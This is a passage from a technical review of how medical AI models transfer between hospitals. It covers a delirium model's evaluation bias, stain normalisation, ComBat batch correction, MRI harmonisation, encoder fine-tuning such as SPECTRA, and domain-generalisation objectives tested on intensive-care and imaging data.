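The AUROCs may be too high at both hospitals. At the first, the live test covered 19,615 admissions, but staff screened only 3,031 admissions for delirium in the same 13 months and found 519 cases. The published sensitivity (83%), specificity (90%) and positive predictive value (19%) are consistent with about 519 cases among all 19,615 admissions, so the researchers seem to have counted unscreened patients as free of delirium. Staff used the model's scores to decide whom to screen first, which made them less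 likely to discover delirium in low-scoring patients. Missing those cases would make the model look more accurate than it was. This may partly explain why the AUROC was only 0.82 in an earlier test where staff had screened every patient. Screening a random sample of low-scoring patients at both hospitals would show how large the effect is.

The same problem affects the claim that the model helped staff find more delirium. At Morningside, the share of screenings that found delirium rose from 9.2% to 19.6% after the model was introduced. Screening patients with higher scores would raise that share even if the number of cases found stayed the same.

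The two hospitals also belong to one health system, so they are more likely to have similar software, note templates and screening methods than unrelated hospitals are. *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* describes a delirium model for older intensive-care patients whose AUROC fell from about 0.85 to between 0.74 and 0.78 on an outside dataset. The patients and data in the two cases differ too much to show that notes helped the Mount Sinai model transfer. Showing that would require testing a version without notes on the same Morningside patients. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* reviewed 29 studies of delirium models based on health records and found that more complex models were not consistently more accurate or easier to transfer.

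## Removing site effects from data and features

Harmonisation aims to remove differences between hospitals' images caused by equipment before they affect a prediction. Researchers do this at three points. Normalisation changes the colours or brightness of an image before the encoder processes it. Batch correction adjusts the numbers in the image's embedding. Tuning changes the encoder so that the same tissue gets a similar embedding whichever scanner produced the image.

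The three methods also differ in what they need from the target hospital: normalisation needs only a reference image, a tuned encoder needs nothing, and batch correction needs data from a group of patients, though usually not their diagnoses. The evidence below comes from studies of images and measurements taken from them, not models that combine several kinds of patient data.

### Normalising colour

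Reinhard normalisation shifts and stretches each colour channel of a slide until its mean and standard deviation match those of a reference slide. Macenko normalisation uses the staining formula given earlier. It estimates the slide's two stain colours and the amount of each stain in every pixel, then rebuilds the image with the reference slide's colours:

new OD = c_H i_H s_H(reference) + c_E i_E s_E(reference)

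The factors c_H and c_E rescale the amounts so that the darkest staining matches the reference.

Neither method separates colour differences caused by staining from those caused by the tissue itself. A tile packed with tumour nuclei is more purple than a tile of normal tissue, even with identical staining. Matching both tiles to the same average colour therefore removes part of the evidence of disease.

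*SemaNorm* (2026) reports that conventional stain normalisation shifts the embeddings of even stain-robust encoders, which suggests that it alters more than colour. The paper's normaliser learns to standardise the stain while keeping the nuclei and the embedding unchanged. It gave the highest accuracy on outside data of the normalisers tested, but the comparison covered only two foundation models and no other neural-network normalisers.

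The effect of stain normalisation on accuracy varies widely. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) used three outside datasets to test tile classifiers built on three encoders. The table shows their accuracy without and with stain normalisation.

| Outside dataset | UNI | Prov-GigaPath | Virchow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.897 → 0.892 | 0.716 → 0.730 | 0.781 → 0.879 |
| 2 | 0.816 → 0.826 | 0.690 → 0.691 | 0.801 → 0.820 |
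| 3 | 0.722 → 0.589 | 0.521 → 0.639 | 0.526 → 0.572 |

After normalisation, accuracy rose in seven of the nine cases, by as much as 0.118. But UNI, which had been the most accurate encoder on every dataset, lost 0.133 on the third dataset. The average gain was 0.019, but a hospital could not have used that figure to predict whether its own accuracy would rise or fall.

### ComBat on two hospitals

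ComBat is the most widely known batch correction. Statisticians developed it for gene-activity data, and researchers now apply it to brain measurements and to embeddings. *Distributed Harmonization* (2024) writes the model for feature g of patient j at site i as

y_ijg = α_g + X_ij β_g + γ_ig + δ_ig ε_ijg

Here α is the feature's overall average, X holds covariates such as age and sex, and β gives their effects. The site adds a shift γ and multiplies the patient's individual deviation ε by a scale δ. After estimating these quantities, ComBat undoes the shift and the scale:

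corrected y = (y − α − Xβ − γ) / δ + α + Xβ

This example uses one feature and two hospitals with equal numbers of patients, and it ignores covariates. The overall average is 120. The hospitals' standard deviations are 7 and 17, so the typical spread is √((7² + 17²) / 2) = 13. Each hospital's scale is its own standard deviation divided by 13.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 140 |
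| Standard deviation | 7 | 17 |
| Shift γ | −20 | +20 |
| Scale δ | 7/13 = 0.54 | 17/13 = 1.31 |
| Patient one standard deviation above average | 107 | 157 |
| The same patient, corrected | 133 | 133 |

After correction, both hospitals have an average of 120 and a standard deviation of 13.

With few patients, the hospital's average is a noisy estimate of its shift. ComBat therefore borrows information from the other features. It first divides each feature by its typical spread, which makes B's raw shift 20/13 = 1.54. It then assumes that the shifts of all features at B follow a bell curve with mean m and variance τ². The raw shift has a sampling variance of δ²/n, where n is the number of patients. Weighting the raw shift and the mean m by the inverse of their variances gives

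γ* = w × raw shift + (1 − w) × m, with w = nτ² / (nτ² + δ²)

Statisticians call ComBat an empirical Bayes method because it estimates m and τ² from the data instead of fixing them in advance. It also pulls the scales towards a typical value in a similar way. If m is 0.5 and τ² is 0.25, then with 100 patients at B, w is 0.94 and ComBat subtracts 19.1 of the 20 units. With five patients and the same raw estimates, w is 0.42 and it subtracts 12.2.

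Including covariates in ComBat preserves real differences between patients. *Comparison of single and multitask learning for predicting cognitive decline* (2021) harmonised grey-matter measurements from 1.5- and 3-tesla MRI scanners with and without age as a covariate. If one scanner had been used mostly for older people, ComBat without the age covariate would remove the effect of their age as if it were an effect of the scanner.

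ComBat also assumes that a covariate has the same effect at every site. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) argues that this assumption is often wrong and leads to flawed corrections. If a measurement falls by one unit per decade of age at one site and by two at another, no single slope fits both, and the error is larger for patients further from the average age.

### When removing the site removes the disease

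Suppose the two hospitals have identical equipment and a disease raises the feature from 100 to 110. At hospital A, 10% of patients are ill, and at hospital B, 90%. The hospitals' averages are then 101 and 109. If ComBat has no information about the diagnosis, it treats the gap of 8 as a site effect and shifts each hospital's values 4 units toward the other's.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
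| Healthy, hospital A | 100 | 104 |
| Ill, hospital A | 110 | 114 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 100 | 96 |
| Ill, hospital B | 110 | 106 |

Correction reduces the average difference between ill and healthy patients across both hospitals from 10 to 3.6. If everyone at A were healthy and everyone at B ill, it would remove the difference entirely, and both groups would average 105.

*Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024) traces the problem to ComBat's assumption that all variation not shared across sites is unwanted. The usual fix is to include the diagnosis as a covariate. In the table, ComBat could then find the true disease effect of 10 by comparing ill and healthy patients within each hospital, and it would remove nothing. The fix fails when every hospital has only ill or only healthy patients, because a disease effect of 10 with no site effect then fits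 the data as well as a site effect of 10 with no disease effect.

The fix also needs each patient's diagnosis, which is what the model is supposed to predict, so using it in a test can leak the answer. Rearranging the correction formula shows that the diagnosis contributes β(1 − 1/δ) to the corrected value. With a disease effect (β) of 10 and a site scale (δ) of 2, two patients at the same hospital with identical raw measurements but different diagnoses would have corrected values 5 units apart.

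Leaving the diagnosis out of the correction is safer for testing, but it makes the correction vulnerable to differences in disease rates, which are common between hospitals. *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* called ComBat a promising solution for pathology embeddings. But when Carretero and colleagues deliberately linked hospital and diagnosis in a later experiment, ComBat lowered the score in 34 of 48 configurations.

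### Correcting pathology images and embeddings

Kömen and colleagues tried stain normalisation on the images and batch correction on the embeddings in their PathoROB benchmark. According to BIFOLD, such corrections substantially reduced hospital-driven errors without retraining the encoders. However, Ebbert and Della Corte note in their summary of the benchmark that performance still dropped across medical centres even when the two methods were combined.

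Stain normalisation alone seems to help more when colour has become a shortcut. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, trained tumour classifiers on data from some hospitals and tested them on data from another. Macenko normalisation slightly improved results for some encoders and slightly worsened them for others. In a second experiment, all the normal training tiles came from one Dutch hospital and all the tumour tiles from another, and the test set reversed this pattern. Without normalisation, AUROC fell almost to zero because the classifiers had learned to recognise the hospital. Normalisation recovered part of the loss.

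Zhang and colleagues' method, GLMP, replaces the image embedding with a text embedding. It groups similar tiles, has a general-purpose model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) describe the cells and tissue in each group without mentioning colour or brightness, and embeds the descriptions. On slides from the two Dutch hospitals, its classifier stayed nearly perfect even when the pattern was fully reversed. On lung-cancer slides it lost accuracy, but was the only method still above 0.5 in the fully reversed test. The two experiments used 56 and 30 slides. On the lung slides, some ordinary encoders were more accurate than GLMP when training and test tiles came from the same hospitals.

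Correcting both the image and the embedding can produce a large gain. In *Input- and Feature-Space Correction for Cross-Hospital IHC Grading*, Lee, Gallardo and Kanan (2026) tested grading models for immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to colour cells that contain a particular protein. They moved the models between hospitals in 12 settings, covering three proteins and two encoders. Their image correction, FIX, beat well-known stain normalisation methods. For the embeddings, standardising each feature worked better than CORAL, which also matches the correlations between features. Using FIX and standardisation together raised macro-F1 by 0.181 over no correction.

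This is much better than Macenko normalisation did in Zhang and colleagues' test at new hospitals. One possible reason is that the encoders, UNI and Virchow2, were trained mostly on H&E slides, which left more room for improvement on antibody stains.

### MRI at an unseen scanner

Rescaling brightness cannot fully harmonise MRI scans, because pulse timing changes the ratio of white-matter to grey-matter brightness, and multiplying every brightness value by the same number leaves that ratio unchanged. Many newer methods therefore use a neural network to separate an image into anatomy and contrast, then redraw the anatomy with the contrast of a chosen scanner.

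*Contrastive Anatomy-Contrast Disentanglement* (2025) tested whether removing site effects from images helps prediction at an unseen site. The researchers trained a model to predict age from brain scans made at two London hospitals, then applied it to scans from a third, either unchanged or converted to resemble those from Guy's Hospital, one of the training sites. Conversion improved the predictions significantly, and more than two existing methods did, although the network had never trained on the third hospital's images. Age is a convenient test because it is known for everyone, but predicting it well does not show that the converted images preserve small signs of disease.

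Many studies judge harmonisation by how well a classifier can still identify the site afterwards. A fall in the classifier's accuracy does not guarantee better predictions on other tasks. In *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026), harmonisation lowered the accuracy of site identification from 0.79 to 0.42 on a dataset of the same people scanned at several sites, but the average error in predicted age hardly changed, from 8.80 to 8.89 years. The researchers trained the age model on harmonised scans from the same dataset, so they did not test prediction at a new site.

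A site classifier trained on raw scans may also do badly on harmonised ones only because the new images differ from its training data. *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (2026) therefore compares such classifiers with ones trained on the harmonised scans, which can learn any trace of the site that remains. The survey *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) warns that better predictions do not necessarily mean the harmonised images are biologically faithful. For example, a network that made every brain look more typical could improve an age model's predictions while erasing a small lesion.

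### SPECTRA

Normalisation and batch correction compensate for an encoder's sensitivity to the scanner without changing the encoder. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, published in November 2026, describes SPECTRA, a method that makes the encoder less sensitive. It needs images of the same tissue recorded in different ways, but no diagnoses.

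Those images come from PLISM, the dataset with 13 staining protocols and seven scanners described earlier. An aligned version divides each of its 91 slides into 16,278 tiles at matching positions. At each position, tiles with the same stain from different scanners show the same piece of tissue. Tiles with different stains show neighbouring sections, which have the same structure but not all the same cells. The researchers trained on the 50 combinations of five scanners and ten stains, and tested on the other 41.

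At each training step, SPECTRA picks two combinations of scanner and stain, and 900 positions on the slide. The encoder turns the resulting 1,800 tiles into embeddings. For each tile in one combination, the task is to find the tile from the same position among the 900 in the other. The loss for tile i is

loss = −log [ exp(s_ii / 0.07) / Σ_j w_ij exp(s_ij / 0.07) ]

where s_ij is the similarity between tile i in the first combination and tile j in the second, and most of the weights w are 1. Suppose the right tile has a similarity of 0.9 and the 899 wrong ones have 0.5. The fraction is then 0.25 and the loss 1.38. Raising the right tile's similarity to 1.0 lowers the loss to 0.54.

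All 900 candidates share a scanner and a stain, so recognising either one does not help the encoder choose between them. The encoder can lower the loss only by representing the tissue consistently when the scanner and stain change. The weights differ for wrong tiles that seem to show the same type of tissue, but the researchers found no general benefit from this.

SPECTRA leaves the encoder's original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, called adapters, that amount to less than 5% of its parameters. The researchers tuned seven encoders three times each. The table gives average results before and after tuning for the PathoROB robustness index, the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity over nine tasks (HEST), and the average AUROC over 38 tasks such as predicting mutations and tumour grade (CPTAC).

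| Encoder | Robustness index | Gene activity (HEST) | AUROC (CPTAC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 0.375 → 0.391 | 0.649 → 0.687 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 → 0.888 | 0.383 → 0.395 | 0.660 → 0.678 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.907 | 0.414 → 0.424 | 0.675 → 0.698 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.908 | 0.395 → 0.412 | 0.664 → 0.690 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 → 0.906 | 0.415 → 0.423 | 0.673 → 0.690 |
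| Virchow | 0.815 → 0.890 | 0.406 → 0.408 | 0.661 → 0.684 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 0.403 → 0.409 | 0.679 → 0.688 |

The researchers used the robustness index to decide when to stop training and which version of each encoder to keep, so the rise in that index is not independent evidence. But this selection is unlikely to explain most of the gain. In a side experiment with other batch designs, they scored Phikon-v2 after a fixed 750 steps, without picking the best version, and its index was still between 0.80 and 0.82.

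The gene-activity and CPTAC results played no part in the selection, so they are better evidence that tuning kept or improved useful information, but their gains are much smaller. For Virchow, the gain in gene-activity prediction was within the variation between training runs. The encoders also became better at matching tiles across the 41 unused combinations of scanner and stain, but those tiles showed the same tissue positions as the training tiles.

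The index can rise substantially while accuracy barely changes. In PathoROB's classification test, tuning changed average balanced accuracy by −0.005 to +0.003, depending on the encoder. Tuning mostly changed which hospital a tile's neighbours came from, and the classifiers were already accurate on these balanced data.

After tuning, calibration got worse for four of the seven encoders in THUNDER, a benchmark with 16 classification datasets. For three of them (Midnight-12k, Virchow2 and UNI2-h), the change was larger than the variation between runs. In the most extreme case, UNI2-h's calibration error on a set of breast images rose from 8.4% to 23.4%, even though its classification score improved. That set has only 132 test images, so the size of the change is uncertain. A hospital that swapped in a tuned encoder would need to recheck its predicted risks and alert thresholds.

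Tuning also made the encoders worse at telling apart 32 classes of tissue from the TCGA cancer archive, with scores falling in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. Hospital and cancer type are linked in TCGA, so the drop could be a good sign that the encoders rely less on hospital differences to identify cancers. It could also mean that they lost real information about the tissue, perhaps because training on neighbouring sections taught them to ignore small differences between cells. Repeating the test with each hospital's slides kept together, as Howard and colleagues did, would help separate the two explanations.

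### A similar method with no published recipe

Four months earlier, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reported similar gains for ten encoders, with the average robustness index rising from 0.72 to 0.87. The two methods produced similar indices for the five encoders covered in both papers. SPECTRA did better with Phikon-v2 (0.836 against 0.806), while Filiot and colleagues did better with Midnight-12k (0.924 against 0.908) and slightly better with two others. Their versions also predicted gene activity slightly better for all five, with correlations 0.004 to 0.006 higher.

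The paper has no method section and does not disclose the training data, the loss, how the researchers paired images, which parameters they changed or how they chose the final versions. The researchers released two of the ten tuned encoders, Phaet (from Phikon-v2) and Mascaret (from Midnight-12k), but no training code. Outsiders can test those two but cannot repeat the procedure or apply it to another encoder. They also cannot tell whether the robustness index influenced the choice of versions, as it did for SPECTRA.

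The reported 43% improvement in performance is based on ranks. The researchers ranked all 20 original and tuned encoders on three benchmarks and added up each encoder's ranks. After tuning, this sum fell by an average of 43%. The underlying scores improved far less. On 63 slide-level tasks, for example, the average rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100.

Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off between robustness and performance, and that holds for most of their averages. But calibration got worse for five of the ten encoders, including Virchow2, as it did with SPECTRA. It improved for UNI2-h, so this kind of tuning does not always worsen calibration.

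The paper also examines why tuning works. In the original Phikon-v2, tiles from three Dutch hospitals with the same model of scanner formed a single cluster, while tiles from two hospitals with other scanners formed a separate cluster for each hospital. After tuning, tiles from different hospitals mixed, and tumour tiles separated from normal ones. In another encoder, H-optimus-0, changing the scanner seemed to shift all the embeddings by roughly the same amount, the kind of shift ComBat removes.

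The researchers nevertheless think that correcting the final embeddings is not enough, because tuning made tiles easier to match across scanners in much earlier layers of the network. This result shows where tuning acts, but it doesn't show that a simpler correction would fail. Applying ComBat to the original embeddings and repeating the matching test would test that more directly.

Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness index does not directly measure how well a model performs a prediction task at a new hospital. Training a diagnostic classifier at one hospital and testing it at another, first with the original encoder and then with the tuned one, would show how much tuning reduces the drop in accuracy. Filiot and colleagues also leave open whether their method works for encoders that combine images with text or other data.

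## Training on many hospitals at once

Developers can train a model on data from several hospitals so that it has to work despite the differences between them. This needs nothing from the target hospital. The simplest version is pooled training, which merges the source hospitals' data and minimises the average loss over all patients. Other methods minimise a different quantity, and federated learning lets hospitals train a joint model without merging their records. Most of the models tested below take only images or only structured health records.

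### Why another hospital can help more than more patients

Suppose a laboratory value predicts death, but more strongly at some hospitals than at others because treatment and testing habits differ. Let τ² be the variance of the link's strength between hospitals, and σ² the chance variation that each patient adds. A model trained on K hospitals with n patients each learns roughly the average link. At a new hospital, the expected squared error of that learned link is

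τ² + τ²/K + σ²/(nK)

The first term is the new hospital's difference from the average, which more source data cannot remove. The second depends on which hospitals happened to supply data, and the third on which patients did. The table uses τ² = 0.09 and σ² = 9.

| Training data | New hospital | Source hospitals | Patients | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hospital, 10,000 patients | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.181 |
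| 1 hospital, 100,000 patients | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00009 | 0.180 |
| 10 hospitals, 1,000 patients each | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.0009 | 0.100 |

In this calculation, using ten times as many patients from the same hospital hardly changes the error, while spreading the original 10,000 patients over ten hospitals nearly halves it. It assumes that the new hospital is the same kind of hospital as the training hospitals. It also doesn't account for a problem in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia data, where merging hospitals with different disease rates let the model use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

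### Pooled training at an outside hospital

In *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) harmonised data on 334,812 intensive-care stays from four databases, one Dutch, one Swiss and two American, and trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. Networks trained on one database lost up to 0.21 in AUROC when tested on another. Networks trained on three databases and tested on the fourth usually did about as well as the best single-database network. This helps a new hospital because it can't know in advance which single database would suit it best. However, the pooled networks often overestimated risks, so they would still need recalibration.

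A smaller Dutch study shows in more detail how far pooling helps. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) predicted which patients would return to intensive care or die within seven days of leaving it. They trained the model on merged data from two teaching hospitals, OLVG and Maasstad, and tested it at Amsterdam University Medical Center. The table gives AUROCs at the Amsterdam hospital.

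| Training data | All patients | Cardiac surgery | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | 0.697 | 0.709 | 0.669 |
| OLVG | 0.705 | 0.756 | 0.661 |
| Both, pooled | 0.711 | 0.759 | 0.666 |
| Amsterdam's own data | 0.765 | 0.773 | 0.681 |

The pooled model beat the better single-hospital model by only 0.006, about as much as results varied between test rounds. It was 0.054 behind the local model overall, but only about 0.015 behind within each group of patients, so most of the gap must come from ranking surgical patients against the others. In Amsterdam, 2.2% of the cardiac-surgery patients and 9.2% of the others returned or died. The pooled model predicted 6.8% and 9.3%, so it ranked too many low-risk surgical patients above other patients who later returned or died. Recalibrating the surgical patients separately would probably recover much of the loss. Maasstad doesn't perform heart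 surgery, so its patients could not help the model learn about this group.

Results for images are similar, though many tests of multicentre training include data from the test hospital in the training set. In Di Vece, Mao and colleagues' *A multicentre benchmark dataset for comprehensive landmark-based fetal ultrasound biometry* (2026), a network trained on one public collection misplaced the ends of the thigh bone in London scans by an average of 90% of the bone's length. The average error was 2% for a network trained on London scans and 1% for one trained on all the collections. But the combined training set included London scans, so the 1% doesn't show how accurate the network would be at a new hospital.

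Tests that mix sites in this way overstate performance more on some tasks than on others. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* compared mixed-site tests of ten pathology models with tests on centres and scanners kept out of training. On the unseen centres and scanners, the models still performed well at deciding whether a slide contained a tumour, but their performance clearly fell when they sorted small patches into several types of tissue. This drop did not show up in the mixed-site tests.

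A European Society of Radiology summary describes models that detect prostate cancer from measured features of MRI images. A model trained on data from one centre and one manufacturer's scanners did not generalise to data from several centres. Models trained on data from several centres did, and they performed as well as the single-centre model on patients from its own centre.

### Variety against volume in pathology

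The earlier comparison of pathology foundation models suggested that variety in the training data may matter more than volume. Part of the evidence came from *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, which tested 19 models on 13 cohorts totalling 6,818 patients with lung, colorectal, stomach or breast cancer. CONCH performed best and Virchow2 was a close second. CONCH's lead was smaller when there were few training examples or the condition was rare.

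The study also found that models pretrained on different cohorts learned complementary features. Combining the predictions of CONCH and Virchow2 beat the individual models in 55% of tasks. This is consistent with variety helping, but CONCH also learns from text and Virchow2 doesn't, so the gain may not come from variety alone. Large training sets also had mixed results in the held-out centre tests. Virchow2 and Phikon-v2 were both trained on very large sets, but Virchow2 was among the most robust models and Phikon-v2 had one of the largest drops in performance. A cleaner test of variety would train the same architecture on equal numbers of slides from a few laboratories and from many.

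### Changing what training minimises

Training on pooled data can favour a clue that predicts well at the largest hospital but badly elsewhere. Several methods try to prevent this by using the loss at each hospital separately. R_e denotes the average loss at hospital e.

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, divides the model into an encoder and a final classifier. It looks for an encoder whose embeddings allow one classifier to be the best possible at every source hospital:

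minimise Σ R_e(classifier, encoder), where the classifier is the best one for that encoder at every hospital e

This is hard to solve exactly, so developers usually minimise the ordinary loss plus a penalty that grows if rescaling the classifier would still improve the result at some hospital:

Σ [R_e + λ × (slope of R_e as the classifier is rescaled)²]

If a marker on the X-ray accompanies pneumonia at one hospital and healthy lungs at another, the best classifier would weight it differently at each, so the encoder should drop it. The method assumes that the remaining signs imply the same risk everywhere, but label shift breaks this assumption even for the true signs of disease. In the earlier example with disease rates of 30% and 5%, the same X-ray implied about eight times the odds of disease at the first hospital. The method also can't detect a shortcut that works equally well at all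 the source hospitals.

Risk extrapolation (V-REx) penalises differences in loss between hospitals:

average of R_e + β × variance of R_e

Penalizing unequal loss across hospitals assumes that the loss differs because the model relies on something unstable, but outcomes are also harder to predict at some hospitals than at others. In Rockenschaub and colleagues' data, 5.5% of patients died in one database and 15.8% in another. A model that used no shortcut and predicted each database's death rate for every patient in it would have a log loss of 0.21 in the first and 0.44 in the second.

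Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) minimises the largest R_e by repeatedly giving more weight to the hospitals with the highest losses during training. This protects a target hospital whose patients resemble some mixture of the source hospitals' patients, but offers no guarantee for other hospitals. It also fails if one hospital has the highest loss because its labels are unreliable, since training then concentrates on fitting the label errors.

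These objectives can choose different models from the same candidates, as in this made-up example with two hospitals of equal size.

| Model | Loss at A | Loss at B | Average | Largest loss | V-REx, β = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | **0.30** | 0.40 | 10.30 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.33 | **0.35** | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | **0.38** |

Pooled training selects model 1, GroupDRO selects model 2, and V-REx selects model 3. Model 3 is worse than model 2 at both hospitals, so a strong V-REx penalty can equalize performance across hospitals by making predictions worse at all of them.

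Augmentation changes the training data instead of the objective. MixStyle works inside an image network, where each channel of features has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ over the image. It takes a second image with mean μ′ and standard deviation σ′, mixes the two sets of statistics in random proportions, and applies the mixture to the first image:

new feature = [λσ + (1 − λ)σ′] × (feature − μ) / σ + λμ + (1 − λ)μ′

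The label stays the same, so the network has to recognise the disease in many styles. The method assumes that these statistics reflect the scanner and not the disease, and the mixtures always lie between the styles of the source hospitals. In *MixStyleFlow*, Safdari, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues try to overcome the limits of such methods with a normalising flow, a type of generative model.

MixStyle did poorly on breast density. Dense tissue is bright on a mammogram, so giving a fatty breast the brightness of a dense one can contradict its label. In *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026), MixStyle did worse on two outside datasets than a simpler method that matched the distribution of brightness values within the breast and ignored the background. That method also changes brightness, so contradictory labels may not fully explain MixStyle's poor results.

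No training objective can teach a model to recognise a sign of disease that is missing from its source data. Banerjee, Thakur and Gupta (2026), in *Human knowledge integrated multi-modal learning for single source domain generalization*, give the example of diabetic eye disease. The abnormal new blood vessels that mark its most severe grade appear in the EyePACS collection but not in Messidor. A model trained only on Messidor therefore can't learn to recognise them, even if its training handles differences between cameras well.

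### DomainBed and fair comparisons

By 2020 there were many such methods, and most papers reported an improvement over pooled training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz then built DomainBed, a common test bench for image classification, and published the results as *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. When they tuned pooled training as carefully as the other methods, none of those methods consistently beat it.

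Choosing settings such as β is part of the difficulty. A developer who picks the value that works best on the target hospital's labels is using information that wouldn't be available in a real deployment. Developers can instead test values on patients held out from every source hospital, or leave out one source hospital at a time as a stand-in for the target. Neither method guarantees a good choice for a target that differs in some new way.

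Later work in medical imaging was also discouraging. Korevaar, Tennakoon and Bab-Hadiashar (2023) found in *Failure to Achieve Domain Invariance With Domain Generalization Algorithms* that these algorithms did not even achieve the invariance they were designed for.

### Tests on intensive-care records

Rockenschaub and colleagues used DomainBed's framework to compare pooled training with five methods: V-REx; GroupDRO; CORAL, which aligns embeddings between hospitals; Fishr, which matches the variance of the training gradients; and MLDG, which simulates transfer to a new hospital during training. They tested every method 12 times, leaving out each of four databases in turn for each of three outcomes. The table gives average AUROCs, calculated from the published results.

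| Method | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis | All 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.818 | 0.795 | 0.747 | 0.786 |
| GroupDRO | 0.825 | 0.798 | 0.740 | 0.787 |
| CORAL | 0.816 | 0.777 | 0.744 | 0.779 |
| MLDG | 0.821 | 0.773 | 0.737 | 0.777 |
| V-REx | 0.814 | 0.740 | 0.691 | 0.748 |
| Fishr | 0.744 | 0.690 | 0.590 | 0.675 |

GroupDRO was significantly better than pooled training in two tests and significantly worse in none, but the threshold was lenient (p < 0.1) and the average gain was only 0.001. V-REx had the largest single gain, raising AUROC for kidney injury in the Swiss database from 0.683 to 0.754. It lowered AUROC for the same outcome in eICU from 0.804 to 0.656, and a hospital without its own labels could not have known which result to expect.

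Three source databases may be too few for a method to learn which patterns are stable. Rockenschaub and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that pooled training also improves as hospitals are added. Earlier studies divided eICU's 208 hospitals by region and found so little drop in performance between regions that special methods had almost no room for improvement.

A March 2026 study is more positive about invariance. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, predicted death, readmission and deterioration from health records at four unnamed hospital systems, training on three and testing on the fourth. They minimised

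prediction loss + γ Σ ‖w_e − w_e′‖² − λ × loss of a hospital classifier

Here w_e is the best linear classifier on the embeddings at hospital e, so the second term penalises embeddings for which the best classifier differs between hospitals. The third term rewards the encoder for making the hospital hard to identify from the embeddings.

Using the invariance penalty and the hospital classifier together raised AUROC at the held-out hospital to 0.842, from 0.819 with ordinary supervised training. AUROC at the source hospitals hardly changed (0.865 to 0.867), so the drop at the held-out hospital shrank from 0.046 to 0.025. Calibration error also fell, from 0.055 to 0.039. AUROC at the held-out hospital was 0.831 with only the penalty and 0.834 with only the classifier, so each seems to have contributed.

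The study doesn't report how much its results could vary by chance, and its AUROCs outside the source come from a single held-out hospital system. Its theory assumes that local practice affects what the record contains but not what happens to the patient, yet treatment often affects both, as in the example of pneumonia patients with asthma. If disease rates differ between hospitals, completely hiding which hospital a patient came from can also remove real signs of illness, as hiding a patient's sex can. The framework can take images and waveforms, but the reported tasks come from longitudinal health records, so the result is weak evidence about multimodal models.

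Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, tested a milder constraint on about 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. Ordinary regression minimises the squared errors. At each hospital, these divide into scatter around the hospital's average error and the average error itself. Anchor regression gives the second part γ times as much weight:

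Σ over hospitals [Σ (error − average error)² + γ × patients × (average error)²]

With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalizes the model more for predicting systematically too high at one hospital and too low at another. The method assumes that a new hospital will differ in the same ways as the source hospitals differ from one another, but to a greater degree. The researchers also developed a version for boosted decision trees.

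They trained on up to six similar databases and used three very different ones, including a Chinese children's hospital, only for testing. When boosted trees predicted creatinine a day ahead, the best γ lowered the squared error by about 1% on four databases and 3% at the children's hospital. A model trained only on local patients would sometimes need about twice as many patients to match these gains.

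Choosing γ was difficult. Leaving out one source database at a time usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too low for the most unusual targets, so a hospital would often gain less than it could. For five of the six similar databases, all the outside data together were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. For predicting creatinine or lactate at the children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100.

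A model trained on pooled data can also be a starting point for local training. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) pretrained a network on several merged databases, then trained it further on a new database to predict death. The network beat models trained only on the new database, particularly when that database had fewer than 5,000 stays.

### Tests on images and on images with clinical data

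*Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology* (Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 algorithms on three tasks in 7,560 training runs. Self-supervised pretraining, which learns from unlabelled slides, and stain augmentation, which randomly recolours slides during training, performed best. Both rely more on knowledge of pathology images than on a general theory of invariance.

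*AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a more recent benchmark that found a clearer benefit from a special objective. Researchers tested six algorithms on prostate MRI and mammograms, leaving out one source at a time. For grading prostate cancer, the best algorithm, Fish, reached an average AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.613 for ordinary training. Fish favours changes to the model that reduce the loss at several sites at once. The gain was statistically significant, but it is for the best of six methods, and an AUROC of 0.678 is still too low for the model to grade cancers by itself.

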